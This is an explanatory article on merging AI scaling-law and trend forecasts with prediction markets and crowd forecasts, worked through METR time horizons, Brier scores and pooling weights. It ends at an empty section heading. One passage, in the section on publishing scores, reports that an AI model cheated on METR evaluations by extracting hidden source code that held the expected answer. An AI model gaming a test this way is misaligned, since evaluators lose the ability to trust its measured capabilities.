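# Combining scaling models with prediction markets and crowd forecasts

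## Scaling models, crowd forecasts and the points where they can be joined

Numerical forecasts of AI capabilities can come from models or from people. A *scaling model* is a fitted relation that predicts AI performance from computing power, data, model size or calendar time. A *prediction market* gathers human judgement through trade in contracts that pay a fixed sum if an event happens, while a *crowd forecast* summarises the probabilities that many people give on a platform. A *hybrid forecast* combines a model's output with human judgement, and each of these is a *component*. Researchers have built hybrids for elections and geopolitics. Using them for questions about AI progress is newer, and few of those questions have resolved.

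### What a curve holds and what a crowd holds

One question in a survey that the website AI Digest ran with the forecasting group behind AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* is what the highest score on the Epoch Capabilities Index will be at the end of 2026. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, produces the index by merging scores from many benchmarks (fixed sets of test tasks) into one scale, so that models from different years stay comparable after the older benchmarks have become too easy.

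The curve for this question is a straight line. According to Epoch AI, the top score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. One of them, o1-mini, scored 136.6. Extending a line from that score at 14 points a year gives about 169 on 31 December 2026. A line with the same slope from Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 154.0 in November 2025 in another Epoch AI table, ends just under 170. The curve contains little beyond a level, a slope and some scatter. The scatter matters because the uncertainty interval for Gemini 3 Pro alone runs from 151.5 to 158.4, about half a year's growth.

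The crowd's answer comes from Manifold's *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026?*, a market in play money. In March 2026 its traders put 29% on a score from 170 up to 175, 21% on the five points below that range and 19% on the five points above it. Their median works out at roughly 172, a little over the line. (The comparison flatters the line slightly, since Epoch published the 14-point slope in September, with six more months of data.)

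Traders can use information that is not yet reflected in any score. *Models, Markets, and the Forecasting of Elections* (Sethi, Seager and colleagues, 2021) describes most models as backward-looking because news affects them only once it moves an input variable, while a market can respond as soon as one trader thinks the news is relevant. A recent example of such news is a review of Anthropic's internal data by METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR reported on 5 November that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its pace of March 2024 to October 2025. METR called the estimate very uncertain and gave a range of 1.3 to 3 times. Part of its evidence was data on unreleased models, which a curve fitted to published scores cannot include. An analyst can add a change in slope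 to a fitted line, as Epoch AI did when it dated a 90% acceleration of the index to April 2024, but only after there are enough later models to show the change.

The way the index is calculated can also change. Epoch adopted a new method in 2026, described in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026). Under Manifold's rules, the resolver then uses Epoch's latest official scores, and may adjust them or declare the question ambiguous. Traders can account for the risk of such a change, but a trend line fitted to the old scores does not.

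Extra information can also mislead a crowd. According to Epoch AI, the median forecaster in a similar survey for 2025 expected a top score of 62% on Cybench, a set of professional cybersecurity tasks, but the actual top score was 82%. Some forecasters had reasoned that laboratories would be reluctant to publish high scores on a hacking test, while others had not extrapolated the benchmark's trend.

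By 11 November 2026 the record on the index stood at 174, held by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, place that above the trend for reasoning models that preceded GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September. The trend line from o1-mini would have been near 167 by then. With seven weeks to go, the record was within the range that traders had thought most likely in March. A single question is not enough to rank the methods.

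### Scaling laws, trend models and mechanistic models

A *scaling law* is a scaling model whose inputs are training resources. It usually takes the form of a power law for the model's prediction error, which in the simplest case is

error = a × C^(−b)

where C is the computing power used in training and a and b are constants fitted to past training runs. Each doubling of C multiplies the error by the same factor, 2^(−b). With b = 0.05, for illustration, that factor is 0.966, a drop of 3.4% per doubling. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, note that such laws have held over several orders of magnitude of computing power. They also note how unclear the link is between prediction error and the abilities people care about.

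A *trend model* has calendar time as its only input. Examples are the line through Epoch's index and the growth trend in METR's *time horizon*. The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate. If the horizon starts at H and doubles every d months, it is H × 2^(t/d) after t months.

The forecast depends mostly on the choice of d, the doubling time. In April 2026 the longest horizon at an 80% success rate was 1.5 hours. The long-run doubling time of seven months that Sarma and colleagues cite would bring it to about 3.4 hours by the end of the year. A doubling time of four months, which fits the more recent models better, would bring it to 6.4 hours. The median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gave 3.4 hours, the same as the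 seven-month projection. METR measured 3 hours and 6 minutes for a new Anthropic model on 8 May, before the survey had closed.

A *mechanistic model* states the steps that link causes to the outcome. Tom Davidson's 2023 model, as Sarma and colleagues describe it, calculates how long AI would take to go from human-level to far superhuman. Its inputs are how fast AI can replace human researchers, how fast hardware gets cheaper and how fast training becomes more efficient.

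Most "mechanistic" models of AI progress are partly curve fits. Their steps are explicit, but the numbers in them come largely from extrapolated trends or somebody's judgement. For example, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) shortens its model's present doubling time for METR's horizon from 5.5 months to 4 in one author's version and 4.5 in another's, mostly because METR's new data points lay on a faster trend. One author also cut the horizon he requires for automated coding from three years to one because a new model had impressed him. If a mechanistic model and a crowd forecast both rely on METR's chart, they share much of their evidence, so combining them adds less than combining two independent sources would.

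### How a price and a median arise, and how to score them

Suppose a contract pays one dollar if an event happens and sells for 70 cents. A trader who thinks the event has a 75% chance expects to make five cents per contract, so she buys and pushes the price up. A trader who thinks the chance is 60% sells and pushes the price down. The price settles when neither wants to trade any more, given how much they can afford to risk, and observers read it as the probability of the event.

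Market prices often need correcting before they can be read as probabilities. On the eve of the 2020 US presidential election, PredictIt contracts for a Democratic and a Republican win in Wisconsin closed at 0.70 and 0.33. These sum to 1.03, and Sethi and colleagues attribute the excess to the exchange's fees. They divide each price by the sum, which gives the Democrat 0.70 / 1.03, or about 0.68. Prices near 0 or 1 are less trustworthy, because a trader who buys at 98 cents can gain very little. On questions decades away, bettors' money is also locked up until the question resolves, which is one reason Sarma and colleagues think markets struggle with long horizons.

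Metaculus, a large forecasting platform, has people enter probabilities instead of trading, and publishes a median that gives recent forecasts more weight. Suppose three people forecast 40%, then 60%, then 75%, and their forecasts get weights of 1, 2 and 4. The unweighted median is 60%. The weighted median is 75%, because the running total of the weights passes 3.5, half of their sum, at that forecast. A median is also less sensitive than a mean to one extreme forecast.

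The usual measure of accuracy is the *Brier score*, the mean squared gap between stated probability and outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. For Wisconsin, the magazine *The Economist* had a statistical model that gave Joe Biden, the Democrat, 97%, against the market's 68%. He won, so the scores on this one question were:

- model: (0.97 − 1)² = 0.0009
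- market: (0.68 − 1)² = 0.1024

Fewer than 21,000 votes decided the state. If the result had gone the other way, the model would have scored 0.94 and the market 0.46. Squaring the error penalizes confident mistakes heavily, so a handful of questions can reverse a ranking.

Some studies use a version of the score that runs from 0 to 2. It adds up the squared gaps for every possible answer, so it counts the same gap twice on a yes/no question, and the market's 0.1024 becomes 0.2048. Halving such a score makes it comparable with the 0-to-1 version used here.

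The Brier score is a *proper* scoring rule, which means forecasters get their best expected score by stating the probability they actually believe. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* gives an example of an improper rule, in which the score equals the probability placed on the correct answer. Under that rule, someone who believes 80% and states p has an expected score of 0.8p + 0.2(1 − p). This rises with p, so they do best by stating 100%.

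The *disagreement* between the two components, D, is the mean squared difference between their probabilities over a set of questions. For Wisconsin alone, D is (0.97 − 0.68)², or 0.084.

### Four points of joining

A scaling model and a crowd forecast can be combined at four points. These points differ in who or what sets the model's *weight*, its share of influence in the hybrid forecast, from 0 to 1.

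1. A formula pools the two outside any market. The simplest is the average, which gives the model a weight of 0.5 and would have put Biden's chance in Wisconsin at about 82%.
2. The model trades. Sethi and colleagues propose a *trading bot*, a program that buys and sells in a market as if it believed the model's forecast, and the hybrid is then the market price itself.
3. Forecasters see the model's output before they answer, and each decides how far to follow it. IARPA's *Hybrid Forecasting Competition*, a US intelligence research programme that ended in 2020, included training for people in how to weigh human and machine judgements.
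4. The market price goes into the model as an input.

The fourth has had the least attention. Sethi and colleagues briefly suggest that an election model could include prices as a variable alongside polls and economic conditions, but they pursue the trading bot instead.

The simplest way to combine a scaling model with a market price is regression. The modeller collects past questions with their prices and outcomes, adds the price to the model's other variables, and estimates its coefficient. Election forecasters can use earlier elections for this, but so few questions about AI progress have resolved that the coefficient would be mostly noise.

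A modeller can get round this by taking a value for one of the model's own parameters from the market. Traders in Manifold's *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?* forecast the number that drives a trend model. They gave an 18% chance to a doubling time under three months and 5% to one over seven months, with a median close to 3.9 months. A modeller can use that spread as a *prior*, the range of values considered plausible before seeing the data, and then narrow it using measurements.

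Each estimate's weight is then proportional to one over its squared standard error, so the more certain estimate counts for more. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a fit to past scores on Epoch's index gives 14 points a year with a standard error of 1, while traders' prices imply 18 with a standard error of 2. One over the squared standard error is 1 for the fit and 1/4 for the traders' estimate, so the fit gets a weight of 1 / (1 + 1/4) = 0.8. The combined slope is 0.8 × 14 + 0.2 × 18 = 14.8 points a year.

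Pricing the slope in a market is attractive because a change in that price would update every forecast the model makes, including forecasts on questions that have no market. A report like METR's of November could move the price within hours.

The arithmetic assumes that the two estimates are independent, but they rarely are. Traders can see the model too, and if they base their price on METR's chart, feeding that price back into the model counts the same data twice and makes the combined forecast overconfident. The contract may also pay on something slightly different from the model's parameter. Manifold's market resolves to a best-fit doubling time calculated at the end of the year, so its spread includes measurement noise as well as uncertainty about the underlying pace. In a thin market, one careless trader's error also affects all the model's outputs.

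### Who should do the weighing

Sarma and colleagues suggest that, at least for human-level AI, decision-makers may learn more from the views of technological change behind the forecasts than from an average of them. People who do want a single number disagree about who or what should set the weight each forecast gets.

Some forecasters would combine model and crowd forecasts with a formula, arguing that even a crude average cancels some of each one's errors and that anyone can check the rule afterwards. Others would have models trade in the market, so that a model's influence rises and falls with its profits. A third group would let people decide how much weight to give the model, because a forecaster who sees its output can judge on each question whether it has missed something. Others would rely on a single source, either because a good market price already reflects any useful information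 in the model or because adding noisy crowd forecasts makes a good model's forecasts worse.

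## Turning a scaling model into a probability that a platform can score

A scaling model outputs a number, such as an error rate or a time horizon in hours. Metaculus or Manifold needs the probability that a particular statement will turn out true, for example that METR will publish an 80% time horizon above four hours by 31 December 2026. To produce that probability, the modeller predicts an AI model's error from its training resources, converts the error into a benchmark score, estimates when a company will release the model and who will publish the score, and compares the result with the question's wording. Researchers have tested the first two steps far more thoroughly than the rest.

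### From training resources to prediction error

The simplest scaling law has computing power as its only input. The most widely used version, the Chinchilla law (named after a language model that DeepMind trained in 2022), has separate terms for model size and data:

error = E + A / N^α + B / T^β

N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model. T is the amount of training text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. E is the error that remains however large N and T become, because text is not perfectly predictable. The modeller fits E, A, B, α and β to small, cheap training runs. If α is 0.34, for example, doubling N shrinks the second term by 21% and does not change the other two.

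Bryant and Liu (2026), in *Practical Scaling Laws*, fitted this law and several rivals to published sets of training runs, leaving out roughly the tenth of runs that used the most computing power. They then predicted the results of those runs. The Chinchilla law was typically off by about 2% on the original Chinchilla runs, 9% on a set in which models were trained on the same text several times, and 10% on another set. The law treats repeated text as new. It also never predicts that a bigger model will do worse, although a large model trained on little data can do so by memorising its examples instead of learning from them. Bryant and Liu's own formula has a term for this. It beat every rival in 16 of 18 tests, usually with an error about a third lower than the best rival's.

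These are good results, but each fit holds only for one architecture, one data mix and one training recipe. An outside forecaster rarely knows N or T for a commercial model, let alone the recipe.

### From prediction error to a benchmark score

A benchmark score cannot rise above 100%, so modellers usually fit a *sigmoid*, an S-shaped curve with a floor and a ceiling:

accuracy = floor + (ceiling − floor) / (1 + e^(−k(x − m)))

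Here x measures how capable the model is. It can be the logarithm of training compute, the prediction error with its sign reversed, or a general score such as Epoch's index. Accuracy is halfway between the floor and the ceiling when x equals m, and k sets how steeply it rises. The floor is the accuracy expected from guessing, which is 25% on a test with four options per question. The ceiling is below 100% if the answer key contains mistakes.

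Small mistakes change the forecast most in the middle of the curve. Suppose accuracy climbs from 10% to 90% while training compute grows a hundredfold, and the modeller puts the midpoint too low by a factor of two in compute. A model whose true accuracy is 50% then gets a forecast of 66%. For a model whose true accuracy is 95%, the same mistake raises the forecast by only about 2 points.

Two papers from 2024 shaped this line of work. David Owen's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* found that training compute predicts average performance across many tasks better than performance on a single task. In *Observational Scaling Laws*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto fitted sigmoids to the scores of public models, using a few general capability factors as inputs, without training any new models. The models in both papers are now several generations old.

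More recent tests give a better idea of how far such fits extrapolate. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, skip prediction error and go directly from compute to accuracy:

−log(accuracy) = A / C^α

For multiple-choice tests, they first rescaled accuracy so that guessing counts as zero. They fitted the formula to smaller runs and predicted runs with up to 6.7 times as much compute. Over twelve benchmarks, the predictions were off by 2.0 percentage points on average and by 5.6 at worst, on the school mathematics problems of GSM8K. They report that predicting accuracy directly extrapolates better than predicting it from a separate fit of prediction error, where mistakes in the first fit carry over into the second.

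Krajewski and colleagues fitted only runs that scored at least five points above guessing. On a hard benchmark there may be no such runs. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Delphi, a series of open models. The largest, trained with 10^23 arithmetic operations, scored 25.9% on GSM8K. A standard fit to models trained with at most 10^20 operations predicted a score 13 points too low. Adding models up to 10^22 operations only reduced the error to 12 points, because nearly all of them scored close to zero and so showed no trend to extrapolate.

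Their remedy is to make the benchmark gradually easier. They show a small model part of a worked solution, or let a stronger model influence its choice of words, until it scores above zero. They then fit one sigmoid to compute and amount of help together, and use it to predict a large model's score with no help. On Delphi, the version with the stronger model came within 3 points of the actual score. Across several model families and three benchmarks, hints cut the median error from 21 points to 4.3.

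Extrapolation distance probably explains much of the gap between a 2-point and a 13-point miss. If the largest training runs grew by a round fourfold a year, 6.7 times the compute would be about 16 months of growth, and a thousand times would be about five years. The smaller miss is encouraging for questions that resolve within a year, provided the models already score well above the floor. But these tests each cover one model family and one training recipe, while platform questions are usually about the best score from any company. Forecasters therefore tend to use a trend model instead, most often METR's.

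### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure. The tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can check the answers. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR pays skilled professionals to do most of the tasks and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. For some tasks it relies on an expert's estimate. It runs each AI system six times per task and fits a logistic curve, which can be written as

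P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

where t is the human time for a task, h is the 50% horizon and β is the steepness. Setting P to 0.8 gives an 80% horizon of h / 4^(1/β). If β is the same for every model, the two horizons keep a constant ratio and double at the same pace.

The ratio is not quite constant. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) reproduces METR figures that give OpenAI's GPT-5 a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, a ratio of 5.5. For the older o3, the ratio was 4.6. Both are higher than the 3.1 expected if a system were equally likely to fail in every minute of work. Length is only part of what makes a task hard. Among tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third and always failed on another third. Still, METR describes the 50% and 80% trends as very similar, which is the main justification for using a doubling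 time from one to extrapolate the other.

The 2025 paper found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, perhaps faster since 2024. In January 2026, METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models on a larger set of tasks and found a doubling time of 89 days since 2024.

In March METR corrected a mistake in its *regularization*, a penalty that stops a fitted curve from taking extreme shapes. Its note *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* reports that the correction lowered recent models' time horizons by up to 20%. A 20% reduction equals about 39 days of progress at a four-month doubling time. The 89-day figure predates the correction, so it is probably somewhat too fast.

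The measurements also get worse as models improve. To find a model's limit, METR needs tasks that the model fails, and it calls values above 16 hours unreliable on its current tasks. Lee (2026) notes in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon of 12 hours had a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours.

### Exponential growth or faster

A fixed doubling time means exponential growth. In a faster-than-exponential model each doubling takes less time than the one before. If the first takes 122 days (four months) and each later one takes 10% less, then n doublings take

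122 × (1 − 0.9^n) / 0.1 days

which never exceeds 1,220 days, however large n is. The horizon would become infinite in about three years and four months. For a question that resolves this year the choice hardly matters. A horizon of 1.5 hours would grow to 7.0 hours in 255 days, against 6.4 with a fixed doubling time. After three years, though, the faster curve has doubled nearly 22 times and the exponential nine times.

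METR fitted exponential, linear and hyperbolic curves (a hyperbola also reaches infinity at a finite date) to models from 2019 to March 2025, and the exponential fitted much better than the other two. One early faster-than-exponential forecast also did badly. A commenter in tdo's thread read the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* scenario as projecting an 80% horizon of four hours by the end of 2025, but the record was still 1.5 hours in April 2026.

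The argument for a faster curve is mostly conceptual. People can carry on with projects of almost any length, so a system that outperformed them at every length should have no finite horizon, and the curve would have to bend upwards for the horizon to become infinite. One reply is that METR's measure counts absolute success rather than success relative to people. People fail at long projects too, so a system could outperform everyone and still have a finite 50% horizon.

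A more concrete reason is that AI systems now help to build their successors. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that METR's November review attributed most of the speed-up at Anthropic to AI itself. This evidence is hard to put into a model. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of what METR found most informative.

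In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi grants that the public models alone could be read as showing a single jump at Anthropic's Claude Mythos and an otherwise unchanged rate of progress, though he thinks the internal data on unreleased models rule this out. The difference matters to a forecaster because a single jump multiplies every later forecast by the same factor, while a steeper slope multiplies them by a factor that grows over time.

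The unit of measurement may also distort the trend. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. It found that difficulty barely changes between tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. Extending an AI system's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

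By Lee's figures, the frontier crossed most of that easy stretch between GPT-4, at 4 minutes in March 2023, and o1, at 40 minutes in December 2024. This could explain some of the speed-up around 2024, but not the growth since. Going from 40 minutes to the 12 hours of Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 still implies a doubling time of about three and a half months.

### From a finished model to a published score

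A question about METR's chart can resolve Yes only if a company releases a good enough model and METR measures it in time. METR says the evaluation alone takes one to two weeks or more, and publication can take much longer. METR also skips some releases, and its tracker listed GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 among the recent models without a value. So a company could release a model in December that passes the threshold, and the question could still resolve No.

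A constant delay harms the forecast less than a changing delay or METR not publishing a number at all. If the published record is always six weeks behind the best released model, the lag is the same at the start and end of the forecast, so the growth in between is the same.

That came close to happening in June 2026. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any public model it had run on the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The measured horizon depended heavily on how METR decided to treat such attempts, and a trend line cannot predict that kind of decision.

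Revisions can also move a score across a threshold. A 20% cut, like the largest in March, would turn 4.5 hours into 3.6. METR's first value for GPT-5 was 2 hours 17 minutes, but by April 2026 Lee gave it as 3 hours. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's latest update, was published on 20 November. It adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports AI Models Lag on Judgment-Heavy Tasks* (2026). A question written in April needs a rule for which set of tasks counts.

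There is also a bias in the other direction. A question about the *best* score resolves to the highest of several noisy measurements, which tends to be a lucky one, so a line fitted through typical frontier models will fall a little below the record.

Wording matters even more for broad questions. Sarma and colleagues report that the median date in a 2023 survey of AI researchers was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labour. Different framings of the same definition moved answers by 10 to 15 years.

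The same problem arises with time horizons if a question is about real work. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that extrapolations of METR's chart greatly overstate what AI systems do inside companies. He cites OpenAI's internal data, in which the 80% horizon on real tasks grew far more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations imply. His criticism has little bearing on a question that resolves by METR's chart, but it could be decisive for one about automated research.

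### A worked example: four hours by the end of 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute's experts also forecast the best published 80% horizon, which was 1.5 hours on 20 April 2026, 255 days before the end of the year. The last column of the table includes further sources of error, which are worked out below.

| Doubling time | Doublings in 255 days | 80% horizon on 31 December | Chance of passing 4 hours |
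|---|---|---|---|
| 207 days | 1.23 | 3.5 hours | 39% |
| 4 months | 2.09 | 6.4 hours | 84% |
| 89 days | 2.87 | 10.9 hours | 98% |

The 207-day figure for the long-run trend and the 89-day figure both come from fits to 50% horizons. Using them here assumes that the ratio between the two horizons stays roughly constant.

Going from 1.5 to 4 hours takes log2(4 / 1.5) = 1.415 doublings. To fit those into 255 days, the doubling time has to be 180 days or less. If the trend were the only uncertainty, the answer would depend only on whether the doubling time is that short.

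The probability must account for four sources of error, each of which is easiest to express as a standard deviation in doublings. The sizes below are illustrative judgements, except where a measurement is given.

**Parameters.** Even if the trend is exponential, the data do not determine the doubling time exactly. If the estimate is 4 months with a standard error of 10%, that error amounts to 0.21 doublings over the period. If this were the only source of uncertainty, the 95% interval would run from 4.8 to 8.5 hours, and the chance of passing four hours would be 99.9%.

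Statistical software usually reports an interval of this kind, and it is much too narrow. It assumes that the modeller has chosen the right curve and the right years to fit, that the inputs behind the trend will keep growing as before, and that METR will keep measuring in the same way. Adding data points narrows the interval further without making those assumptions any safer.

**Functional form.** The main question here is which trend continues, since exponential and faster growth differ little over 255 days. Putting 50% on the four-month doubling time and 25% on each of the other two gives an average of 2.07 doublings and a standard deviation of 0.58. These weights are judgements. Sarma and colleagues note that the field has few resolved forecasts to calibrate against and no independent validation of its influential models, so there is no good record of how often such trends break.

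**Future inputs.** Companies may release models sooner or later than usual, or change how much computing power they use. One argument for a slowdown is that recent gains came from expanding reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) from a small share of total computing power, and that this share cannot keep multiplying. AI systems that speed up research are a reason to expect faster progress. At the four-month doubling pace, a standard deviation of 0.4 doublings is about seven weeks early or late.

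The interval of 5 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 implies a standard error of about 0.95 doublings. For resolution details (noise, revisions and missing evaluations together), half that error, rounded up to 0.5 doublings, seems reasonable because an 80% horizon near four hours is well inside the range of METR's tasks.

If the four errors are independent, their squares add:

√(0.21² + 0.58² + 0.4² + 0.5²) = 0.89 doublings

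The distribution for the year-end horizon then has a median of 6.3 hours and a 95% interval from about 1.9 to 21 hours. Four hours is (2.07 − 1.415) / 0.89 = 0.74 standard deviations below the median, so the horizon has a 77% chance of passing four hours. The weighted average of the three percentages in the table is also 77%.

If the true chance is 77%, a forecaster who states 77% has an expected Brier score of 0.177. Stating 99.9% raises it to 0.230, which is nearly as bad as the 0.25 from always answering 50%.

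An actual forecast for the same year has a similar width. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* describes a forecast for the best 50% horizon at the end of 2026, with a median of 24 hours and a 20th to 80th percentile range of about 15 to 40 hours. The trend alone gave a little under 20 hours, but the authorchose a higher median in case the recent pace was faster. If the logarithm of the horizon is normally distributed, the range implies a standard deviation of roughly 0.84 doublings. The author later called the forecast too low because Claude Opus 4.6 had reached 12 hours in February.

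The April calculation was soon out of date. Starting from METR's 8 May value of 3 hours 6 minutes, with 237 days left, even the 207-day doubling time gives 6.9 hours. With the same weights and errors, the chance of passing four hours rises to about 96%. That is a little too high if the new record was partly due to luck.

The only relevant figures from the November update so far are second-hand. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the news site The Information, gives a doubling time of about 3.6 months and puts GPT-6 Astra at roughly a human work week, which is probably a 50% horizon. If a work week means 40 hours and the 50% horizon is still about five times the 80% horizon, the 80% horizon would be near eight hours, twice the threshold. But the new tasks may have changed that ratio, and a platform would still have to decide whether a value from the new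 task set counts.

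## Combining by formula: the case for pooling and how the weights are set

A trend model with a four-month doubling time puts METR's best 80% time horizon at 6.4 hours at the end of 2026, while the median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey expected 3.4 hours. Anyone who needs a single number can use the source with the better record or pool the two forecasts with a formula.

Wang, Hyndman and colleagues (2022), in *Forecast combinations*, review more than fifty years of research and consider it well established that combined forecasts are, on average, substantially more accurate than the forecasts that go into them. Picking a single forecast still looks safer to many people. Larrick and Soll (2006), in *Intuitions About Combining Opinions*, found that people commonly expect the average of two judges' estimates to be no more accurate than the average judge. This is wrong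 if the two estimates ever fall on opposite sides of the truth, because the errors then partly cancel.

### What averaging does to a Brier score

Let m be the model's probability for an event, c the crowd's, and y the outcome (1 or 0). A *linear pool* is a weighted average of the probabilities:

p = wm + (1 − w)c

Its error, p − y, is the same weighted average of the two errors. Squaring it gives

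(p − y)² = w²(m − y)² + (1 − w)²(c − y)² + 2w(1 − w)(m − y)(c − y)

The two errors differ by m − c, so twice their product equals (m − y)² + (c − y)² − (m − c)². Substituting this and collecting terms leaves

(p − y)² = w(m − y)² + (1 − w)(c − y)² − w(1 − w)(m − c)²

Averaging over a set of questions turns the three squares into the model's Brier score M, the crowd's Brier score C and the disagreement D:

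pooled score = wM + (1 − w)C − w(1 − w)D

If the event happens, the Wisconsin forecasts of 97% and 68% have an average score of 0.05165 with equal weights. Subtracting their disagreement (the squared distance of each forecast from their average), 0.021025, gives 0.030625, the score of an 82.5% forecast. Krüger (2024), in *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool*, proves the same identity for a family of scoring rules, including a common one for full probability distributions.

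The identity holds however the questions turn out. With equal weights, the pool scores D/4 better than the mean of its two components' scores, so whenever they disagree, pooling does better on average than choosing one by coin toss.

On a single yes/no question, though, the average can never beat both components. The outcome is 0 or 1 and both probabilities lie in between, so both forecasts err in the same direction and the average is always further from the outcome than the better one. Over several questions the better one can change. In this invented example, both events happen:

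| | Question 1 | Score | Question 2 | Score | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 95% | 0.0025 | 55% | 0.2025 | 0.1025 |
| Crowd | 65% | 0.1225 | 85% | 0.0225 | 0.0725 |
| Average | 80% | 0.0400 | 70% | 0.0900 | 0.0650 |

The average comes second on each question and first overall, because squaring the errors gives extra weight to the one large miss that each component makes. Sethi and colleagues describe the same pattern in the 2020 election, where the model gave Biden a high chance of winning Florida, which he lost, and market prices treated Minnesota as uncertain, though he won it fairly easily.

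### The best weight

The pooled score is a quadratic function of w. Its slope is M − C − (1 − 2w)D, and setting that to zero gives the weight with the lowest score:

best w = ½(1 − (M − C)/D)

In the invented example this is ½(1 − 0.03/0.09), or one third. Both pooled probabilities then become 75%, and the score falls to 0.0625.

The formula gives the model a positive weight only if M − C, its excess score, is smaller than D. To see why, write the model's error as its difference from the crowd plus the crowd's own error. Squaring and averaging gives

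M − C = D − 2 × mean of (m − c)(y − c)

If the crowd already uses all the information in the model, the model's departures from the crowd are noise unrelated to the crowd's mistakes. The mean is then zero, the model's excess score equals D, and its best weight is zero. If the model tends to be above the crowd when the crowd is too low, the mean is positive and the model should get some weight, even if it is the worse forecaster.

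The next table shows how much pooling can help. The crowd scores 0.15 throughout, and D is 0.04, which means the components typically differ by 20 percentage points.

| Model's score | Best weight on the model | Score at best weight | Score at equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.140 | 0.140 |
| 0.16 | 0.375 | 0.144 | 0.145 |
| 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.148 | 0.150 |
| 0.18 | 0.125 | 0.149 | 0.155 |
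| 0.19 | 0 | 0.150 | 0.160 |

An equally weighted average scores better than both components as long as the gap between their scores is less than D/2, which is 0.02 here. The gain is modest, at most 7% in this example, and it shrinks quickly as the model gets worse.

A forecaster finds out which component was better only afterwards, so comparing the pool with the better component is unfair to pooling. When the components score 0.15 and 0.17, someone who picks the better one every time only ties with the simple average. When they score 0.15 and 0.19, the average scores 0.16, and someone picking one component has to be right more than 75% of the time to do better. This is probably the best argument for pooling on questions about AI progress, where neither component has much of a track record.

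A wrong weight also costs little. Compared with the best possible pool, it raises the score by

D × (w − best w)²

With D at 0.04, a weight that is off by 0.2 costs only 0.0016.

### Weights for numerical forecasts

Bates and Granger worked out the corresponding weight for numerical forecasts in 1969. Let σ₁ be the standard deviation of the model's error, σ₂ that of the crowd's, and ρ the correlation between the two errors. If neither forecast is consistently too high or too low, the weight on the model that minimises the variance of the combined error is

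w = (σ₂² − ρσ₁σ₂) / (σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂)

This has the same form as the Brier formula, with the error variances in place of the scores and the denominator, the variance of the difference between the forecasts, in place of D. If the errors are uncorrelated, the formula reduces to weighting each forecast by one over its error variance.

Suppose, for example, that errors in forecasting a year-end time horizon have a standard deviation of 1 doubling for the model and 0.8 doublings for the crowd. Both numbers are invented, though the first is close to the 0.89 estimated earlier for METR's horizon.

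| Correlation of errors | Best weight on the model | Error at best weight | Error at equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.39 | 0.62 | 0.64 |
| 0.5 | 0.29 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| 0.9 | −0.40 | 0.78 | 0.88 |

The model's weight falls to zero when the correlation reaches σ₂/σ₁, the ratio of the smaller standard deviation to the larger, and turns negative above that. *The forecast combination puzzle*, by Claeskens, Magnus and colleagues, also shows this for the general case. When the weight is negative, the model's errors are much like the crowd's but larger, so the truth probably lies on the opposite side of the crowd's forecast from the model's. Few forecasters would trust an estimated correlation enough to use a negative weight. If a trend model and a crowd both rely on METR's chart, a correlation of 0.8 is quite possible, and in this example the model would then add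 nothing.

A poor forecast gets little weight even if its errors have a low correlation with the other forecast's. If the errors are uncorrelated but the model's are three times as large, the model gets a weight of 0.1. *TimeSeek* (Lee, Mostafa and Shastri, 2026) compared ten language models with prices on Kalshi, a regulated US prediction market. The language model whose errors were least correlated with the market's was the second-worst forecaster of the ten.

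### Pooling the time-horizon forecasts

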